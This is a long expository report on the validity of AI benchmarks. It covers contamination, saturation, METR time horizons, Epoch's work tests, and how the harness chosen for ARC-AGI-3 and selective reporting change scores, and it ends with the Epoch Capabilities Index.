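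Good evidence for each step in a chain of inferences may not support the whole chain. Reynolds writes Warr(C) to mean that the evidence supports an inference C well enough for its intended use. Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not guarantee Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁), where C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing the first inference and then the second. Suppose one study finds a mistake in 10% of the legal memos that a model writes, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of the mistakes in memos by junior colleagues. Combining these figures suggests that only 1% of the model's memos would contain a mistake after review. But the second study measured how well lawyers catch mistakes made by people. If the model's mistakes look more plausible and lawyers catch only half of them, 5% of the memos would still contain a mistake, five times the combined estimate, even though both studies were accurate.

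To find gaps like this, Reynolds recommends recording what each study tested, which cases it covered, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If the end point of one study doesn't match the starting point of the next, someone has to supply evidence for the missing step. Even if two studies match, it may not be possible to combine them, for instance because both relied on the same data or because an average in the first hid differences that matter in the second.

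One could object that this adds nothing to the older work of Michael Kane, who held that anyone using test scores should spell out and support every assumption between the score and its use. Reynolds accepts that Kane's approach has room for all of this, but answers that evidence about AI comes from separate studies by developers, academics and customers, so nobody is responsible for checking whether the studies fit together. Kane also assumed that a chain existed when he said it was only as strong as its weakest link. However, the paper's main worked example uses hypothetical results, so it explains how the reasoning can break down but not how often it does.

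GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath applies to one model in one test setup, working on problems that have a definite answer. It doesn't measure whether the model can choose problems worth attempting, which a research mathematician also has to do, or whether its work would be useful to other mathematicians, which is partly how they judge research.

### The trouble with "general" benchmarks

The argument that no benchmark can measure general ability goes back to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. Researchers at the time treated ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress in vision and language. The paper compares them to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The visitor finds rooms of arbitrarily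 grouped objects and, at the end, a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. A benchmark, whatever its name, is likewise a limited collection that particular people put together for particular purposes.

A small sample can support a broad claim. Pollsters can question a thousand people and estimate the views of millions because they know which population they are sampling from. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that call for intelligence, so a benchmark can't be a random sample of them. It can be a random sample of something narrower, such as the bugs that users reported in a certain program last year, and the narrower claim is much easier to defend.

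Bean and colleagues checked how carefully researchers make such claims. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "benchmark" and "language model", which left 2,189 papers, and a small language model narrowed these to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

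| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | About 37% |
| At least some items from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

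Only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that the reviewers considered widely accepted. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested concept, because some people would call a model harmless if it refused to discuss medicines, while others would call it useless. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by measuring something easy to define, such as finding a route on a map. The 42.6% figure for reused items includes benchmarks that took only part of their content from an older one, while 7.7% took all of it from another benchmark.

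The lack of statistics matters most when two models' scores are close. Suppose a model answers 35 of 50 questions correctly (70%). If the questions are a random sample of the ones the tester cares about, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly lie between 57% and 83%, so another model that scores 76% may be no better. When a table ranks models to a tenth of a point on so few questions, their order is mostly due to chance.

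The review's measurements are imprecise too. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers also end in 2024, so they predate the tests that people now cite about Astra, such as ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld 2.0. The review is evidence about common academic practice, but readers still have to examine the newer tests one at a time.

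### Contamination and saturation

Reusing old questions increases the risk of contamination, which happens when test items or their answers get into a model's training data. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, including forums and teaching sites where people post exam questions with solutions. Suppose a model can solve a share p of a benchmark's tasks without having seen the answers, and remembers the answers to a share c of the tasks, regardless of difficulty. It will score c + (1 − c)p. If p is 50% and c is 30%, the score is 65%, and a more able model that has not seen the answers could score lower.

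Testers guard against this by keeping questions secret, writing new ones after a model's training has ended, or rewording old questions and checking whether the score drops. These methods don't address a milder form of the problem, in which developers train a model on large numbers of tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its actual items. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school drilling its pupils for the American SAT. Pupils taught this way do learn some of the subject, but they learn the exam better. Hong and colleagues include such training among the reasons why benchmark scores have outpaced AI's effect on the economy.

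Answers to open research problems cannot leak, because no one has found them yet. OpenAI reported at Astra's launch that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This is useful criterion evidence for the mathematics benchmarks because it makes it unlikely that the model's high scores come mostly from memory.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, became saturated in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and OpenAI called this saturation. Later models can improve on that score by at most 2.4 points, and a single faulty problem could account for a difference that small.

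Astra's score shows that the model can solve very hard problems of this type, which sets a lower limit on its ability. The benchmark no longer sets an upper limit, which a developer or government needs to argue that a model can't yet do something dangerous. Replacing a saturated test gets more expensive as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer and the people who set the human baseline have to be experts. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives an example with 50 new tasks that take a specialist 32 hours each. Two human attempts at every task would need 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. METR has already expanded its original set, in which most tasks took people eight hours or less, but its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated by early that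 year.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

The most direct way to learn whether a model can do a job is to give it the job. Epoch AI does this with its own staff's regular tasks. Each model has to find the background material and use software tools to produce finished work. A score of 100% on the employee checklist means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the first round, in October 2026, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

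Hong repeated the exercise in November with six recent models and published the results on the 17th. Epoch graded the work by hand. None of the models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so a firm with a lower threshold might already have accepted that work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

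The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for testers who use language models as graders to save money. Human graders can mark a model down for poor judgement about research, but a model grader with the same weakness may not notice it.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on tasks from Epoch's own work. Kan and colleagues found the opposite order on GDPx, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. Both tests use realistic professional tasks, so we would expect them to agree. The most likely reason they don't is that "real work" covers many different abilities. Epoch's tasks come from a small research group that writes about AI, while GDPx includes chip design and quantitative trading. An employer choosing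 between the two models would learn more from testing them on its own tasks than from either ranking.

A model that averages 82% is also further from automating the work than it sounds. If it gets most of a report right, somebody still has to read the whole report to find the errors, and may have to redo the analysis to be sure. Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effect comes task by task, when a model becomes good enough at a task that nobody needs to check its work. On this view, a rise from 65% to 82% might save an employer little, while a smaller rise that lets the model meet every item on the checklist could save a great deal.

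### METR's update of November 2026

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and on these the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

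The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the 27-hour horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. METR timed only a few people on some tasks and estimated the time for others because no human succeeded at them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be inaccurate if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because their faster work would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

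The measure also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, then rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Human time is therefore a reasonable guide to difficulty for long software tasks, but a poor one for short tasks.

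METR added tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff did not consider any of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had already included a task with conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September. Such tasks are relevant to AI research because researchers constantly have to decide which of several plausible arguments is worth following up.

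The models have nonetheless improved at these tasks. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This conflicts with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being one its researchers would want to use.

### A biased sample of work, or a lag

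One reading of these results is that checkable tasks are a biased sample of work. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers can run it on a very large scale when a program can decide whether an attempt succeeded, as with code that must pass tests. Researchers also like checkable tasks because they are easy to score. Benchmarks therefore consist largely of the tasks on which models improve fastest, so the trend in benchmark scores exaggerates progress at work in general.

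Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this argument. Three of its four measures of progress showed strong evidence of acceleration when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though a program can score that benchmark too. WeirdML is unusual in giving models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data on WeirdML, so it may have missed a change. If the result is right, models don't necessarily improve quickly at a task just because a program can check their answers,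 and what developers choose to train for also matters.

Data from inside AI companies also fit the first reading. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that at a success rate of 80%, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

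A second interpretation is that judgement lags behind and will catch up. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores is some evidence for this, because human judges decide the results and many of the projects are creative. The improvement at designing evaluations also supports it, as does Epoch's decision in October to drop a chart-making task because a model had become good enough at it.

Naam's numbers would weaken this reading only a little if horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's but started later. The ratio between the two would then stay constant, and a factor of 33, which is about five doublings at 3.6 months each, would amount to a delay of 18 months. Someone who expects AI to transform research soon could accept that delay without changing much else. Naam reports, however, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October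 than extrapolations from benchmarks would predict. We would expect a widening gap if real work depended on abilities that improve more slowly.

His evidence for this is only suggestive. The benchmark figures in his comparison are extrapolated from Epoch's index and may be wrong for long tasks. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the internal horizon even as the models improved. On the other side, METR's two ratings for evaluation design show the direction of change but not its speed, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

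The two readings are compatible. The first is well supported as a description of current models, which are much better at checkable tasks than at the judgement that Epoch and METR tested. The second is about how models change over time. Evidence from a few kinds of task supports it, but there is no reliable estimate of how long the lag is. METR (2026) kept the two separate when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

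A model can affect real work long before it automates all of it. METR also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with far more access than outsiders usually get, and concluded that AI may be making progress there about twice as fast, according to Newsroom America. This study bears more directly on real work than any benchmark, because it concerns researchers' everyday use of the models. Other people can check little of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

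## How the test setup changes the score

A benchmark that measures the right ability can still give a misleading score if the software around the model hinders it. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same hidden games in ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, no leading model had reached 1% on these games. Much of the rise since then came from better models, but part came from testers changing how they ran the test.

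### The games and the people who played them

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The picture changes only in response to a move, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and adds little beyond how to enter a move. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, which later levels combine with others. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowing a language or a culture would give no advantage.

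Anyone can study the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps two other sets of 55 games hidden. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, whose games pass through the developers' servers and could leak, and reserves the fully private set for a competition in which programs run offline. Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence, because people can build a harness around games they already know. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

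Before the launch, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people on each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. But in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players completed every level in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who played another did.

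### How the score works

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), measures how many moves a model needs compared with people who are also new to the game. For each level, h is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, and a is the number the model took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

If the median is 10 moves, a model that takes 10 gets 100% for the level, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that finds a shortcut gets at most 115%, so one lucky level can't dominate the result. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about another harness, gives this cap from the official scoring program, and ARC Prize's scoring rules set the same cap. The formula in ARC Prize's paper also squares the cap, which would allow 132%.

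Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels with medians of 10, 20 and 30 moves, and a model takes 10, 40 and 30. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 100%, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/6, or 75%. If it never finishes the third level, its game score drops to 25%. Very efficient play on the early levels can't make up for missing the later ones, because the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average of the game scores.

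The human baseline is a median that excludes everyone who failed the level, so it is harder to match than a median of all testers would be. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. On the other hand, the score counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one, at any cost.

ARC Prize also changed its scoring rules in April 2026. It replaced the second-best player with the median player as the baseline and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together, these changes added about half a percentage point to scores. The same update included new versions of many public games, according to its release notes. Scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different tests.

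### From under 1% to 38%

The table follows the scores through the summer of 2026. The standard harness is the plain interface that ARC Prize uses for every model.

| Month | Model | Score | Games | Harness | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Semi-private | Standard | ARC Prize |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Semi-private | Standard | ARC Prize |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Semi-private | Standard | ARC Prize |
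| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | Standard | ARC Prize |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private | Standard | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public | Standard | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's own settings | OpenAI |

At first, ARC Prize blamed the models for the low scores. It reviewed 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Models identified what a key did without working out how it helped them win, or mistook the game for Tetris or Breakout. Some finished a level by luck and learned nothing from it. GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but failed to act on it.

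Sol's score puzzled OpenAI's staff because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness that they found by looking at Sol's attempts. Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of its early moves.

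OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and the headline comparison changes both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The result also casts doubt on ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis, at least for GPT-5.5, because a model that can't retain its plans will look as if it never commits to them. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Claude Opus 4.7's behavior, because ARC Prize found that it stuck to wrong theories.

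The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol with 30.2% for Opus 5. The two models played different games with different harnesses, so the scores don't show that Sol was better at the games. With the standard harness, Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which supports the paper's account of how difficult the two sets are.

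### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September using two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

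| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

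With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but only about 3 with the adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to redo it, which takes a lot of effort, while one that keeps its reasoning can mostly continue with a plan. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. In runs where both harnesses solved a game, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

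ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences in the table, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, may be due to chance. Chance may also explain why low effort scored 18 points lower than none with the standard harness, although that is a large gap.

The comparison that spread at the launch, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, was invalid because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The Next Web (TNW) also printed it, then corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, an eightfold increase that is still remarkable for two months. Most of the gain from 7.8% to 99.9% therefore came from the model, although the launch comparison implied that all of it did. The other fair comparison would test both models with their developer's settings on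 the same hidden games, but the nearest figure for Sol, OpenAI's 38.3%, comes from the public games.

### A common interface or the developer's settings

ARC Prize used a plain interface because it wanted to measure how well a model copes with something new, without help from people who had studied the games. Its early tests showed how much such help can distort a score. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. On a variant of another public game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a further one the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that a score from a specially built harness partly measures the skill of the people who built it. It also argued that a future AGI should not need such help.

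The same experiment could have been a warning that a low score can come from the test setup. The score went from 0% to 97.1% without any change to the model, so the model must already have had some of the necessary ability, and something in the plain setup kept it from using that ability.

Giving every model the same interface also treats them equally only in a limited sense. OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays in the conversation. An interface that deletes this reasoning handicaps them much more than it does a model that writes its plans in its visible replies. The human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so keeping the models' reasoning arguably makes their test more like the human one.

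After OpenAI published its study, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet gave a different standard for acceptable test setups. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between developers less even, but considered that acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

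ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, which suit different purposes. The standard score is more useful to a researcher who wants to compare models given the same help. A company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's recommended settings will learn more from the Provider Adapter score, because that setup is closer to the product its staff will use.

The choice between the Provider Adapter and the standard harness can reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, the first model to do so, but 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists its best score as 97.7%, below GPT-6.2 Astra's. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap of the three, with 97.5% on the adapter and 49.8% on the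 standard harness. Which of these models is best at unfamiliar games therefore depends on whether each may use its own memory features.

### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that saturating them would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra saturated them. It reasoned that the games are a narrow sample of what people can learn. They have fixed rules, a small grid and a definite way to win, while real-world problems are often open-ended. No set of puzzle games covers everything that Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

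When ARC Prize published the human results in the spring, it wrote that "we do not yet have AGI" and called the data "the receipt". Critics could say that if a low score was evidence against AGI, a perfect score ought to be evidence for it. It is, but it's weaker evidence because it only removes one objection, whereas a real failure would rule AGI out, since a system that can learn anything a person can learn would have to manage these games. The weak point in ARC Prize's argument was the low score, which came partly from the setup and so was poorer evidence of a real failure than it looked.

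Astra's result refuted the ARC Prize staff's expectation that AI would keep needing many more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The RHAE score can't show how far ahead Astra was, because the total is capped at 100%.

The efficiency here is only in the number of moves. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score could also reflect practice on similar games. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had seen large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions of the benchmark. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's code for which number stands for which colour when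 reasoning about a puzzle made of numbers, although nobody had told it the code. There is no comparable evidence about Astra and ARC-AGI-3, and the hidden games differ from the public ones by design, which makes such practice less useful.

### Choosing a setup after seeing the scores

Sol's low score clearly came partly from poor elicitation. Two general settings were enough to show that OpenAI's models were better at learning a new game than the official scores had suggested. Before July 2026, a reader of those scores could reasonably have concluded that the models were almost incapable of it.

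A good setup can also help a weaker model score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the annual ARC Prize competition, where entries run without internet access. It used an open model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The agent tested its guesses with a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on the scoreboard that competitors see during the contest. Frieder attributes the score to many small improvements, including extra training for one of the entries, rather than any single one. The score doesn't show that the open model is better than Astra, which scored 62.7%, because the system was built for these games and took a different test.

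Trying many setups and reporting only the best result inflates the score. Suppose a setup scores 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Someone who runs it five times and reports the best result will report about 66% on average. Reporting the best score from five equally good harnesses has the same effect. Even when the harnesses differ in quality, the best score partly reflects luck.

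A rule for repeating failed attempts has a similar effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran all the public games with one model, repeated those that scored below 80 with a second model or a higher effort setting, and kept the higher score for each game. They disclosed the rule and kept it the same throughout the test, but it raises scores even when the models play no better. If a game scored 60 or 100 with equal probability on every attempt, a single run would average 80, while this rule would produce an average of 90. Users with a new problem can't follow the rule because, without a score, they don't know when to try again.

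ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows that several other teams reported scores between 99% and 100% on the public games in July. ARC Prize does not verify these scores by default. The scores show that the models could play the public games with a suitable harness, but they are weak evidence of how well the models would play unfamiliar ones.

Testers can avoid this inflation by adjusting settings on one set of tasks and taking the final score on another, as the International Network advises. Having separate public and hidden games makes this possible. In its policy, ARC Prize also tells developers not to use its hidden tests for repeated rounds of improvement.

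Company announcements rarely follow such a strict procedure. Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five published numbers had changed, TNW reported. The ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft that journalists received and 99.99% in the live post. The first matches Astra's result at maximum effort, and the second is close to its best result at any effort. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score. Benchmaxxing would have made little difference here, since Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort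 with the adapter, but it would matter a great deal when comparing two models a point apart.

### What a report has to state

Two scores of about 99% can mean very different things depending on the test setup. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the exact model and its effort setting, the benchmark version and the set of tasks. A report of a score should name the tester and describe what the harness kept, deleted or added, including any tools. It should give the number of runs, how the tester combined them, and how many setups the tester tried before choosing this one. It should also state the limits on moves, text and money. For example, ARC Prize normally stops a model once it has taken five times the median number of human moves on a level.

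| Detail | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | Zeng and colleagues, 99.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Claude Opus 4.8, then Claude Fable 5 on games below 80 |
| Games | 55 semi-private | 25 public |
| Tester | ARC Prize | The harness's developers |
| Harness | Retains reasoning and summarises long histories | Has the model write each game's rules as a program and plan with it |
| Runs | One at each of six effort levels, this being the best | A second run on low-scoring games, keeping the higher score |

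Cost belongs in the report because a harness can raise a score by using more computing. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the previous version of the benchmark, a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% but increased the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Given that increase, a buyer might reasonably prefer the model without the harness, despite its lower score.

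ARC Prize publishes more of these details than most testers, but it doesn't always follow its own policy. The policy limits a single run on the semi-private games to $10,000, yet each of Astra's twelve runs cost more. ARC Prize also promises to label each result with its harness, but its summary table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without these labels. A reader who relies on the table can easily repeat the mistake made at Astra's launch.

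## Putting AI progress on a single scale

OpenAI's score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra two months later, both using the standard harness. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to the model's, so a model that cuts its moves to a fifth can raise its score 25-fold. Without the squaring, the rise would be fivefold. OpenAI's eightfold rise therefore doesn't mean that Astra is eight times better than Sol at learning a new game.

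People who say that AI is accelerating or hitting a wall are comparing the size of recent gains with earlier ones. That comparison only makes sense if the relative size of the gains doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Temperature and exam marks

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal steps represent equal differences in the quantity measured. If a room warms by 5 degrees in one hour and by 10 in the next, it warms faster in the second hour. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin.

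Exam marks put people in order without showing how far apart they are. Someone who gets six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but hardly 50% better. Going from four to six might take a week of revision, while going from eight to ten might take a year. Suppose a model's benchmark score goes from 20% to 50%, then 80%, then 90% in successive years. If the remaining questions are much harder than the rest, the last gain could be the biggest improvement of the three, even though it looks like a slowdown.

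Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every existing measure of AI has this problem. He published the essay in August, while working as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought. He points out that a score shows how much better a model is only if it meets two conditions. It has to give the right spacing for whatever the test measures, and that has to match what people care about. Sprint times meet both conditions for sprinters, because someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Footballers' sprint times fail the second. Faster players tend to be better, all else being equal, but nobody would measure how much better Zidane was than an ordinary professional by timing them both.

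### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. A single benchmark can't cover the whole range, since an early model such as GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath and a current one would get nearly everything right on the tests of 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that

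score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. α is high if the tasks are about equally hard and low if they range from easy to very hard. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

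Solving the formula for C − D converts a score into a capability gap: C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α. A slope of α = 1 gives the following results.

| Score | Capability minus difficulty |
|---|---|
| 27% | −1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |

A model that scores 88% is therefore two units above one that scores 50% and three above one that scores 27%. A gain of 7 percentage points from 88% to 95% counts for as much as a gain of 23 percentage points from 27% to 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, all these gaps would be half as large.

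Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. X's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is three units more difficult. If model Y scores 50% on the hard benchmark and model Z scores 50% on the easy one, Y is three units more capable than Z.

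The scores never fit perfectly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that came closest to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D would predict the same scores, and so would doubling every C and D and halving every α. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On its published scale, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Astra's 166 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores on that scale.

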